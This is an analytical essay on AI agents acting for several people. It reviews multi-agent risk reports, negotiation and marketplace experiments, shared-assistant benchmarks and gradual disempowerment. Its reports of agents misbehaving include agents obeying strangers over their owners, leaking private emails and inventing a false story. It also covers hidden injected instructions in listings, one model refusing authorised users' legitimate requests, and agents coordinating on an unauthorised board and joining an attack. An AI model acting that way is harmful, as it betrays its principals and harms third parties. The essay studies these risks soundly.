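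Hammond and colleagues also cite researchers who argue that combining preferences is neither necessary nor sufficient for pluralistic alignment. A system could instead give priority to the worst-off, treat people as equals, or follow principles that everyone could accept. Gabriel and colleagues propose that a system should not unjustifiably favour its user, its developer or a group in society over the others, so their proposal also covers people who never gave the system an instruction.

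All of this takes up one paragraph. The scope rule, read strictly, would exclude this material because it concerns a single agent. Hammond and colleagues include it because they end their report by considering what multi-agent risks mean for existing work on safety, governance and ethics.

### People with weaker agents

The chapter on ethics also discusses "agentic inequality", the gap between people with strong agents, or many of them, and people with weak agents or none. A stronger agent might persuade, out-negotiate or exploit a weaker one in ways that are hard to regulate. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues thought access to AI was not much more unequal than access to other internet services. They worried that this would change as models used more computation per request, because customers could then pay directly for better performance.

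They suggest that governments subsidise access to AI, and that developers build agents that can withstand stronger agents. These remedies would help people whose agents lose arguments they ought to win, but would not remove other differences in bargaining power. If Ben had as good a negotiator as Ana, her agent could no longer trick his, but the Nash bargaining solution would still give her 7 of the 10 units because she owns a well.

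### Who pays and who is to blame

Hammond and colleagues see two obstacles to holding people legally liable for what their agents do. First, it is often unclear who, if anyone, is liable for harm that a single agent causes. Liability often depends on someone having failed to take reasonable care, but the developer and the user may both have had no reason to expect the harm, and there is little case law on what they ought to expect. Second, even if each agent has a responsible owner, a court may have to divide responsibility among several owners.

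Existing law might help divide responsibility. Under joint and several liability, a victim can claim all her losses from any one of the responsible parties, who can then try to recover a share from the others. If Ana's and Ben's pumps together dry out Cleo's fields, and both owners were careless, Cleo could claim all her losses from Ana, who could then try to recover a share from Ben. But if both owners took reasonable care, Cleo might get nothing, which could also happen if only one pump had caused the damage.

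Hammond and colleagues also worry about "accountability diffusion", where responsibility can become unclear when several AI systems act together, much as people in a group sometimes fail to help because each assumes that somebody else will. They propose ways to share credit, blame and responsibility among the systems, which should encourage the systems to limit the harm they cause together.

Critch and Krueger, by contrast, left responsibility with the people who delegate. Blaming an agent may be useful if it changes how the agent behaves, but it does not compensate Cleo. Hammond and colleagues do not explain how blame among the agents should relate to blame among their owners.

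### Agents that represent people in decisions

Hammond and colleagues raise a more hopeful possibility in their chapter on governance. If many people and organisations delegate to agents, their interests might become easier to represent, because the agents could take part in new, larger-scale methods of collective decision-making. Governments could also build platforms to collect citizens' views.

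The idea takes up only a few sentences, and Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they almost entirely neglect the benefits of multi-agent systems. They do not discuss how an agent would find out what its principal thinks about a new question, whether she could withdraw a vote it had cast for her, or whether someone with ten agents would get ten votes.

### How Hammond and colleagues describe ARCHES

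Hammond and colleagues cite ARCHES early on to support their point that alignment alone does not prevent conflict. In their review of related work, they list it among writings on catastrophic and existential risk, along with Critch and Russell's 2023 taxonomy. They describe both as framing these risks in terms of "delegation to AI systems and the responsibilities of those doing so". This is accurate, but they do not adopt ARCHES's four categories of delegation or its distinction between comprehension, instruction and control.

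They say the earlier works differ from their own in scale and evidence. The earlier works offer "illuminating vignettes of possible catastrophes", while they themselves want "more concrete examples at a more modest scale". This fits their stated aim to ground each risk in real events, earlier research or new experiments wherever possible.

That is a good reason to prefer the flash crash to a story about human extinction, but a weaker reason to leave out disagreements between principals, which can be quite small and concrete. Fickinger and colleagues had already simulated two people who try to mislead a shared robot on a small grid, and the scope rule would exclude even that experiment.

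### What the case studies test

Hammond and colleagues list 13 case studies and mark which failure modes and risk factors each one illustrates, but they do not sort the cases by principal. The classification below is this reference's own and is based on their descriptions of the cases, not on the original studies.

A case has several principals if its AI systems act for different people, firms or states, real or simulated. It has one principal if all the systems in an incident act for the same party. The principal is unspecified if the description gives the agents tasks or goals but does not say whom they serve. A case counts as testing disagreement among people only if it varies, measures or tries to settle a difference in what people want.

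| Principals | Case studies |
|---|---|
| **None specified (8)** | Cars with different driving rules; shared fisheries, pastures and rivers; manipulation of a financial benchmark; repeated rewriting of news articles; cooperation across generations of agents; three cases on attacks, safeguards and overseers |
| **Several (3)** | Models in charge of eight simulated states; German petrol prices; the 2010 flash crash |
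| **One (2)** | Automated deterrence and defence, where each system served one state; one case on attacks, safeguards and overseers |

By this rule, none of the 13 cases tests disagreement among people. Some do involve opposed interests, since German drivers would have liked cheaper petrol and the investors in the flash crash were competing for profit. But these cases are about what the algorithms did to prices, and the opposed interests are taken as given.

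Some of the coding is debatable. If we assumed a different owner behind each car, fishing agent or trading program, several cases would move from "none specified" to "several", but the answer about disagreement would not change. The fishery is probably the closest to an exception, because its agents have to share something scarce. But in the result that Hammond and colleagues report, a group succeeds if the resource survives, even if one agent takes nearly all the fish.

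The classification describes what the examples cover and doesn't measure how much the researchers cared about the people involved. Hammond and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate failures between agents, and most of the cases do.

### The Australian reports

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) wrote *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* for Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, with government support. The report covers the narrower situation of "governed" environments, which Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* describes as ones where there is control over the configuration and deployment of every agent. If one organisation has that control and counts as a single stakeholder, the situation is single/multi delegation.

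The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which commissioned the report, gives five examples of the failures the report covers: one unreliable agent can derail a complex process, communication breakdowns can spread, and agents can share blind spots, fall into groupthink or fail to coordinate. All five are about how agents behave, and none requires people to disagree.

Reid and colleagues also discuss how managing agents compares with managing staff, and whether workers come to trust automation too much and lose their own skills. These topics concern how well people can supervise agents, not whose instructions should prevail. The question of whose instructions should prevail can arise even inside one company, as in Yang and colleagues' test cases, where the chief executive and the engineer had the same employer.

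The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a follow-up that Gradient Institute prepared, covers agents that interact across organisational boundaries. It maps selected risks to the controls that might reduce them and the parties who can act on them. This addresses part of the multi-principal problem, because a company cannot simply reconfigure another company's agent. But knowing who can act on a risk does not settle who should decide when the organisations disagree.

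### The 2026 governance memo

In September 2026 the foundation behind Hammond and colleagues' report released a memo on governing agents that different parties develop and operate. It drew on a workshop held in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* summarises five areas for action:

- Identify agents, through standard IDs and registries of models, so that it is easier to establish who is accountable for them.
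- Evaluate how agents behave with other systems, including whether they conflict, collude or give in to hostile influence.
- Monitor agents continuously, with automated containment that can respond as fast as they act.
- Report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- Incentivise responsible behaviour through liability, insurance and the standards that buyers set.

Identification and liability deal directly with the people and organisations behind the agents. If every pump had an ID, Cleo could find out whose agent had drained the reservoir, and liability rules might then give her a claim against its owner. The summary does not list a way to decide how much water each person was entitled to, although liability rules would be easier to apply if people had already settled that.

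The summary also leaves open who would control the automated containment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), which announces a seminar on the memo, raises the broader question of which actors should develop, implement and oversee such measures. The foundation planned to discuss how governments, industry, civil society and researchers could share this work. This question is about who governs the agents, which is separate from how principals who share an agent should settle their differences.

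### Named, excluded and absent

Hammond and colleagues name several multi-principal questions, including how one agent can respect many people's values, what happens to people with weaker agents, and who pays for harm. They exclude disagreements between people that would be essentially the same with one AI system, even if those people have many systems. The 2025 Australian report limits its scope differently, by assuming control over all the agents.

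Hammond and colleagues give no procedure for deciding who belongs among an agent's principals, or what an agent should do when members of a group give it contradictory instructions. They discuss changes in people's preferences mainly as an effect of AI systems. In one example, a user relies on one agent for news and another for social media posts, and the two together entrench the user's views.

The reports partly address who may stop an agent. They call for people to stay involved in high-stakes decisions, and suggest that regulators could require pauses when interacting systems behave too erratically. But they do not specify which people should have this power when those people disagree. One of their examples is an American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it, but decided to trust it.

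## What happens when AI agents act for people with different interests?

None of the 13 case studies in Hammond and colleagues' report tested a disagreement among people. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers ran experiments that specified whom each agent served. In one, the agents served real people who were trading their own belongings. Some experiments gave each person an agent, as in the example where Ana and Ben each had a pump, while others had several people share one agent.

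### Sixty-nine employees and their belongings

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long classified-ads market that the AI company Anthropic set up for employees in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Each of 69 volunteers received a budget of $100 and spent less than ten minutes telling Anthropic's model Claude what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Anthropic then gave each volunteer a Claude agent with instructions based on the interview. The agents posted listings, haggled in ordinary English and closed deals without consulting anyone. Afterwards, people met and handed over the goods.

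Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead. Only one of the all-Opus versions counted, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Because the same people offered the same items every time, Anthropic could estimate how much the choice of model mattered.

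For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The mean price was about $20, so each difference was 12–13% of a typical sale. Participants with Opus also completed about two more deals. In the starkest case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent acting for the same owner sold it to the same buyer for $38.

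The bike's owner may well have been happy with either price. She wanted to get rid of it, and the buyer wanted a bike, so both gained from the sale. With the weaker agent, she received $27 less and the buyer paid $27 less. The agents cooperated well enough to reach a deal each time, and both outcomes are Pareto-efficient, so they differ in how the two people divided the gain.

The estimates cover only completed sales, and Anthropic notes that they could overstate the effect if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and at least one asked his agent not to haggle because he wanted his coworkers to think he was nice. Strangers with more at stake would presumably bargain harder.

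### Did the losing side notice?

After the trading ended, Anthropic asked participants to rank the results of all four versions without telling them which version was real or which models had represented them. Twenty-eight of the people who ranked the results had been represented by Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other. Seventeen of them preferred the Opus agent's results, and 11 preferred the Haiku agent's. Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents.

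Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this reasonably well. The rankings are weaker evidence because a split of 17 to 11 among so few people is consistent with either no preference or a substantial preference for the better agent.

It would be even harder to notice in an ordinary market. These participants could compare four outcomes, but a seller normally sees only the price she got, so she can't tell that a better agent would have got $65 for her bike.

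Some participants told their agents to be friendly, and others told them to make very low offers. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or what buyers paid. They also had no significant effect on what sellers earned, once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. Anthropic acknowledges some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed. If Anthropic's result holds more widely, choosing a better model may help a person more than giving her agent better instructions.

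### How much a weaker agent costs

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a similar question with simulated principals and many more negotiations. They collected the retail prices of 100 real products, including phones, cars and houses, and had nine language models bargain over a random sample of 50. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, with five budgets for the buyer. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated.

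When the strong model DeepSeek-R1 bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got an average of 6.1% off the retail price. When the much older GPT-3.5 took over as the seller, the discount rose to 17.4%. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer instead, the discount fell to 3.0%. Across the three weaker models they compared with DeepSeek-R1, weak sellers received 7–14% less money than a strong seller would have, and weak buyers paid 1–2% more. (The average payment was over $1.4 million, so a few expensive properties probably dominate the money figures.)

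In Anthropic's market, having a weak agent cost buyers about as much as it cost sellers. Zhu and colleagues found that it cost sellers far more, possibly because their negotiations used a known retail price. Two strong agents settled only about 6% below that price, so a buyer whose weak agent paid the full price would lose little by comparison. A seller with a weak agent could be pushed much further down, towards the wholesale cost or even below it.

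It is also unclear whether larger models reliably negotiate better. Zhu and colleagues tested six sizes of the Qwen2.5 model and found that larger versions got better deals as both buyers and sellers. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports no consistently strong link between size and performance on its own benchmark. It also reports that buyers' agents paid higher prices when the seller had a monopoly. A good agent can make the most of its principal's position, but it can't give the principal another seller to buy from.

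*Agentic Inequality* (2025) considers differences in people's access to agents and in the number and quality of the agents they have, but the experiments by Anthropic and by Zhu and colleagues varied only quality. Nobody in their markets had to bargain without an agent or could use dozens of them. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what happens to people who have no agent, who may have the most to lose.

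*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reviews early evidence of this kind, including Zhu and colleagues' results, and accepts that people with weaker agents predictably lose. It discusses two remedies proposed by others: giving everyone a basic agent, and letting agents deal only with others of similar ability. The second would be hard to apply when a shopper needs something from one particular merchant. But the paper argues that online platforms already have tremendous power over their users, and that agents working for those users could do much to reduce it. Whether agents would increase inequality overall depends partly on how unequal people are without them.

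### An agent's mistake or a failure between agents?

A person can get a bad deal because the other side's agent is better or because her own agent ignores her instructions. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the small model Qwen2.5-7B agreed to a price above its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with less than 3% for each of the six strongest models. Some agents revealed their budget despite being told not to, and then paid more than the retail price. In both cases, the agents failed their own principals by exceeding their authority.

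A less obvious problem arose when buyers set generous budgets. As budgets rose, their agents bargained less, and the average discount fell by nearly nine percentage points between the tightest budget and the most generous. No agent had to break a rule for this to happen, but a person who sets a limit of £12,000 for a car usually hopes to pay less, and the agents had instructions to get the lowest price they could.

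Anthropic's participants had a different problem. They could not check a purchase before it became binding. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another employee's agent arranged for someone to spend a day with her dog, and the two agents' conversation included an invented story about moving house. Neither case did much harm, but the story shows that an agent can make false statements to another person without its principal's authorisation. Anthropic says the lack of human approval does not reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents.

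The largest simulated market is Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), in which up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants, each had their own agent. The customers wanted particular dishes and amenities. If the average price of an order was $10, a customer valued a suitable meal at $20, so she gained $11 by paying $9. If her agent paid $8 at a restaurant without the parking she needed, she got no value from the meal and lost $8.

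The best models came close to the highest possible total gain for customers when the researchers showed them the three most suitable businesses. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and more search results often reduced the gain further. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents that contact more unsuitable businesses also receive more poor offers, and may accept one.

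Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60–100% of the time. This doesn't hurt the customer when all the offers are equally good, but when they differ, a restaurant with better food at lower prices can lose the sale because its agent replied a moment later. Restaurants would then have a reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better meals.

Bansal and colleagues attribute customers' losses to agents' mistakes, not to a mismatch between the agents' goals and what their principals wanted. That explanation seems right for the hasty purchases, and newer models may be more patient. It fits less well with another of their tests, in which businesses advertised awards they had not won or falsely claimed that the authorities had closed their competitors. Some of these descriptions also contained hidden instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet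 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics, while several weaker models sometimes sent all their payments to the dishonest business. A better agent protects the customer here, but the problem starts with a business willing to deceive her.

The loss in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) is closer to a failure of interaction. The paper examines supply-chain bargaining in which each firm's agent may have private information, the same difficulty that prevented the sale of the van. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, but they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational agents. With losses from delay included, they captured only 66.2% of the possible gains, compared with 96.4% for the ideal agents. The size of this loss depends on how much each round of delay reduces the gains, and in this model the reduction is evidently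 quite large. Still, agents that settled sooner could have left both firms better off.

Interaction between agents can also go wrong on a far larger scale when they have only one principal. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was running in July 2026 exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Disagreement between clients isn't needed to explain what the agents did, because they all belonged to OpenAI.

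### One assistant for several coworkers

When people share an agent, the main questions are whose instructions it follows and whether it tells one person what another said in confidence, since there is no rival agent to bargain against. Yang and colleagues measure both in tests where a chief executive and an engineer give the agent contradictory orders.

In these tests, each simulated employee has a level of authority from 1 to 10. The model has to list the instructions it will follow, and it loses points both for accepting an instruction it should refuse and for refusing one it should accept. Among the best models, Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored 96.9. GPT-5.2, also a recent model, scored only 57.1.

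When users' requests conflicted, models also became worse at carrying out the instructions they had correctly accepted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% with compatible requests to 86.8% with conflicting ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86% to 62%.

Yang and colleagues set priorities so that the person with more authority always prevails when orders conflict, while everyone counts equally in the scheduling task. The researchers stress that they are not recommending a fixed ranking. They think real assistants should take their authority from explicit rules that others can audit, and that users should be able to contest an assistant's decisions.

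In Yang and colleagues' privacy test, simulated employees tried to obtain restricted information, sometimes by claiming permission they did not have. The researchers scored each model on how well it kept this information from people who weren't allowed to have it, and separately on how often it helped people who were entitled to an answer.

| Model | Protecting restricted information | Helping authorised users |
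|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever revealed a secret, but it also failed many people with legitimate requests. For example, a director of human resources might be unable to get salary figures. GLM-5.3 did well at both protecting secrets and meeting legitimate requests, so the trade-off seems avoidable. Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting information fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, so a single question is a poor test of whether an assistant can keep a secret.

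Protecting privacy may be easier in these tests than in an ordinary office. *MuPPET* (2026), another benchmark of privacy in group conversations, points out that an assistant may have neither a clear description of the social structure nor an explicit privacy policy to follow. Larger groups also make it harder to keep track of who is who. The paper argues that researchers may therefore be underestimating the risk.

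Scheduling was the hardest task for most of the models. Even GLM-5.3, the best at it, found a valid meeting time in only 80.1% of cases. Success fell as groups grew and when people revealed their availability gradually instead of all at once. *CalBench* (2026) sets a similar task for several assistants, each of which can see only its own user's calendar and has no authority over the others. It measures whether they find a time, how much private information they reveal, and how they share the burden of moving other appointments. Few of the other tests described here measure how a group divides such burdens, but meeting times that work for everyone can still be unfair if the same person always has to rearrange her day.

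### Agents that obey strangers

Yang and colleagues told their models who held which role. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied six agents that had to work out each person's role from emails and chat messages. The agents had persistent memory, email accounts and wide control over their own virtual computers. Each had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions. For two weeks, 20 researchers interacted with the agents, often trying to make them misbehave.

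The agents complied with most requests that came from people other than their owners and did not look obviously harmful. One researcher claimed to be in a hurry and asked an agent for a list of recent emails. It gave him the senders and subjects of 124 messages, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine unrelated ones.

In another test, the researchers placed invented personal details in an agent's mailbox. The agent refused when someone asked directly for the social security number in an email. But when asked for the whole email, it sent everything, including the number, bank account details and medical information, apparently without recognising that the email itself was sensitive.

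A third case did involve two people who wanted different things. A researcher who did not own the agent gave it a made-up password, asked it to keep the password secret, and then asked it to delete the email containing it. The agent had no way to delete an individual email. After she had twice approved a more drastic step, it wiped its own email setup, which its owner then had to reinstall. The agent had acted on an outsider's request against its owner's interest in a working agent, and the email she wanted deleted was still on the provider's server.

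The agents did refuse some requests. One declined to arrange a meeting between its owner and someone it found suspicious, but gave away the owner's private email address in the process. Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not estimate how often failures occur. Their agents were early prototypes with very few restrictions, so a company could probably prevent some of these incidents by checking identities and limiting what an agent can open.

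The agents in this study needed to recognise that the strangers were not principals and had no right to give these orders, rather than weigh the strangers' wishes fairly against the owners'. Any rule for settling disagreements among principals depends on this ability, because without it, someone posing as a committee member can gain that member's influence.

### AI as a mediator

The studies of shared assistants mostly examine whether a system follows a rule that someone else chose. AI could also help people agree on what to do. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues argued in *Science* that it can help people find common ground in democratic deliberation. Critch and Krueger distinguish disagreements about facts from disagreements about plans, and a mediator that helps with one may not help with the other.

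*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) studies how AI facilitators affect the sharing of facts in groups. Its 414 participants formed 138 groups of three, and each group discussed several candidates, one of whom was the right choice. A third of the groups had no AI facilitator, a third had one that worked with individual members, and a third had one that worked with the group as a whole. The facilitator that worked with the whole group was best at bringing out information about the right candidate. In half of the groups that had it, at least two of the three members had access to everything exceptional about her by the end. These groups also rated the quality of their discussion 0.38 points higher, on a five-point scale, than groups whose facilitator worked with individuals.

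This is encouraging for a committee whose members want the same thing but have different information. Ana and Ben want different things, so they could share every fact about the reservoir and still disagree about what to do with the water.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) comes closer to their situation, because its groups of three had to divide money among charities, and people can sincerely prefer different causes. In one of its two studies, groups had either no facilitator, one that summarised the discussion, or one that used a different strategy called "principles". Average satisfaction was 4.5 in all three conditions. Participants' sense of being heard was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind.

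These groups were apparently fairly content without help, which left little for a facilitator to improve. The money was also for charity, and people dividing their own wages or water would have more reason to hold out for a larger share and to suspect a mediator that proposed a smaller one. Real groups also often include someone the others can't risk upsetting. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) focuses on such groups and considers counterarguments and mediation as ways for AI to support a dissenting member.

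When a group that includes AI agents reaches agreement, it may not be the one its human members would have reached alone. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports on games in which people and AI agents repeatedly described things to one another and could settle on shared expressions. A few agents in a group helped the humans converge on their own conventions. With a more even mixture, neither side fully adapted to the other and agreement became unstable. When agents were a large majority, agreement was strong again but shifted towards expressions the agents had introduced. People at first resisted wording that seemed to come from AI, then accepted it as it became the norm.

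The result is a reason not to judge mediation only by how often people agree, even though agreeing on how to describe a picture matters much less than agreeing on how to divide water, and a single mediator is not a majority. A useful test would also compare the final agreement with what each person wanted at the start, and check whether the mediator had moved some people much further than others.

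### What short experiments leave out

Anthropic's market lasted a week, and Shapira and colleagues' study lasted two. In Zhu and colleagues' study, agents negotiated over each product for at most 30 rounds and then started afresh with another. Bansal and colleagues note that their market was static and that its agents did not learn from what had happened before. A longer experiment might find that customers abandon agents that always take the first offer, or that businesses learn to exploit such agents.

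The length of an experiment matters particularly for inequality. If a weaker agent costs someone 13% on every sale, she is worse off each time, but the gap between her agent and other people's need not grow. It would grow if the lost money kept her from buying a better agent that would have won her better terms. Anthropic asks whether agents could compound existing inequalities in this way. Its experiment could not test this, because the company assigned the models at random and nobody could spend their earnings on a better one.

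The study designs also hold institutions fixed. Yang and colleagues' simulated employees cannot change the ranking, appeal to a manager or stop using the assistant. In a real company, an engineer who learns that the assistant always sides with the chief executive might stop telling it about problems. Managers might rely on its summaries and hold fewer meetings, until the engineer has nowhere else to raise an objection. Or the company might write clearer rules about who decides what, and everyone might be better off. Researchers would have to follow real organisations for years to learn which of these happens, and compare them with similar organisations without such assistants to learn whether the assistants were responsible.

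## Is gradual disempowerment a problem of many principals?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what happens as institutions change around AI, over a much longer period than a week-long experiment can cover. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many ordinary decisions to use AI, even if no AI system tries to seize power. They think the loss could become permanent and might end in human extinction.

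Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly than usual. For them, an economy or a government is also aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want.

### Why institutions have needed people

Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas do the work, mostly for their own reasons, and because she earns enough to pay for it. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and for over a century about 60% of the country's output has gone to paying for labour. Businesses therefore need people as both customers and workers, even though nobody designed the economy for people's benefit.

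Governments also rely on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, which has given them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. States that get most of their revenue from oil depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

Culture, which for Kulveit and colleagues includes beliefs and habits as well as art, has had a similar limit. Harmful ideas often spread, but ideas that ruined the communities that held them tended to disappear with those communities.

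People also influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think that the systems' need for people may matter more, and that this is easy to miss because nobody has seen a society that could do without its people.

### What changes when AI does the work

Earlier machines replaced people in particular tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to decide what to calculate. AI may eventually do both. A company that has a person check every decision would then be slower than rivals that don't. Companies can also copy software much more easily than they can train staff. Once people expect AI to take over a profession, they have less reason to spend years learning it, so human skills may decline before AI can do the work.

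In one simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore not be good evidence against the argument.

In the milder version of the scenario, people grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In the more severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

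Governments that tax the profits of AI companies would need productive citizens less, and automated weapons would not refuse orders as soldiers sometimes do. AI systems could also keep a harmful ideology going without many human followers. "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023, is an early and fairly harmless example of culture that machines help to spread. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models adopt the same personality.

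### How a loss in one place spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that an obvious response, taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, shifts the burden to the state. Citizens would depend on the government for money when it no longer depended on them for revenue and had less reason to care what they thought. If the government also regulated AI-made news and entertainment to protect people from manipulation, it would gain power over what voters see.

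Companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco firms did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the ties between the economy, culture and the state do not automatically protect people, because anyone with influence in one can use it to gain influence in the others.

This argument is more convincing as a warning than as a prediction. The same ties can also help people, since voters who still have political power can use it to protect their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues show how losses could spread, but they do not estimate how strong the effect would be compared with opposing forces.

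### Obedient agents are enough

Suppose ten firms in a town employ a hundred people each. Each owner tells an AI agent to cut costs, and each agent replaces the staff with software. The firms sell mainly to other automated firms elsewhere, so their profits hold up. A thousand people lose their wages, and the town loses the tax it collected on those wages.

Every agent has obeyed its principal, but no agent was acting for the people who lost out. The agents have not exchanged any messages. They haven't colluded, because the firms are still competing. If each firm is now as profitable as it can be without taking profit from another, there is also no conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense.

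Conflict could speed up gradual disempowerment, for example if rival countries rushed to automate their armies. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only that people and institutions follow their own incentives. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) labels the gradual loss of control "multi-agent". In its outline of how this would happen, AI displaces human labour and people then lose their autonomy, but no step requires AI systems to interact with each other.

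### Three similar risks in ARCHES

Critch and Krueger described much of this in 2020. Three of the risks in ARCHES resemble parts of the later argument.

| Risk in ARCHES | What goes wrong | How *Gradual Disempowerment* differs |
|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated development | Separate groups' decisions combine to produce an AI technology that humanity cannot survive | The harm can come from how institutions use AI, without any single dangerous technology |
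| Economic displacement | Machines do most of the producing and trading, so people have nothing to bargain with | The loss extends to culture and the state |
| Human enfeeblement | People become physically or mentally weaker because AI does so much for them | People can lose influence even if their abilities stay the same |

The closest match is economic displacement. In Critch and Krueger's scenario, idealists set up autonomous corporations to make industries such as finance more transparent or efficient. Other autonomous corporations take over mining, oil drilling and forestry. If these corporations can supply one another with everything they need, people can no longer influence them through trade. Critch and Krueger also count this as uncoordinated development, because nobody in particular would be responsible for the machine economy as a whole.

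Enfeeblement, the loss of human skills, is a different worry from gradual disempowerment, because people could do well on every numeracy test and still have no say in how their country is run. Critch and Krueger feared that people who had lost their skills would mismanage dangerous technology left by earlier generations, and suggested tracking abilities such as numeracy and attention span. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking institutions instead, for example by measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how complicated laws have become.

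The two works also differ in what they count as a disaster. ARCHES leaves out futures in which people survive but do not flourish, partly to avoid debating what flourishing means. Kulveit and colleagues would consider a comfortable but permanently powerless humanity an existential catastrophe.

### Revival or resemblance?

David Krueger co-wrote both ARCHES and *Gradual Disempowerment*. Jan Kulveit is the first author on *Gradual Disempowerment* and co-wrote Hammond and colleagues' report, which appeared a month later.

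Kulveit and colleagues cite ARCHES only once, in their review of related work, where they quote its advice to consider the side effects of "many AI systems interacting". The next paragraph of ARCHES explains that many different stakeholders will want a say in governing powerful AI. Kulveit and colleagues don't mention this, or use the four categories of delegation in ARCHES.

They quote Critch and Russell's 2023 taxonomy at greater length and say one of its risks matches their own. In that story, automated companies gradually take over, and people cannot agree on when or how much to slow the process.

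*Gradual Disempowerment* can therefore fairly be called a revival of ARCHES's concern about economic displacement, which Critch had continued to raise in his stories about a "production web" of automated companies. It doesn't revive the research on how several people can instruct or stop an AI system together. Kulveit and colleagues do recommend more representative democratic processes, better tools for collective bargaining, and AI delegates that faithfully argue for people's interests. These ideas resemble parts of ARCHES, but the paper gives each only a line or two.

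### What joint instructions can and cannot repair

There is still a good case for treating gradual disempowerment as a multi-principal problem. Unlike a prepotent technology, the process in much of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario would stop if everyone agreed to stop it, but people don't reach that agreement. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes the pressure on them to delegate. Whoever hands more over to AI gains at the expense of those who hand over less, while each handover reduces the control that people have left. Many separate acts of delegation could then produce a result that none of the people delegating wanted. To prevent it, they would have to decide who slows down first and who accepts the resulting disadvantage.

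The case against treating gradual disempowerment as a problem of many principals is that people in the scenario mainly lose bargaining power, and letting them instruct a system jointly may not restore it. Suppose an employer and her workers can produce 10 units of value together but nothing apart. The Nash bargaining solution gives each side 5 units. If AI then lets the employer produce 9 units without the workers, only 1 unit depends on their cooperation. The same rule splits that unit equally, so the workers get 0.5 units and the employer gets 9.5.

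If a single AI system served both sides faithfully, using a rule they had both accepted, it would carry out this division. The workers get less because the employer hardly needs them, not because either side has misunderstood or disobeyed the other.

Now suppose the workers can veto the use of the AI. The employer's fallback drops back to zero, and each side gets 5 units again. A veto can therefore restore the workers' share, even though a say in the AI's instructions cannot. But the employer has no reason to grant a veto once she can manage without her workers. The workers would have to win one before then, probably through legislation, and hope that it lasted.

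A veto also doesn't address competition from those who aren't bound by one. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if some countries forgo the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose citizens have the least influence.

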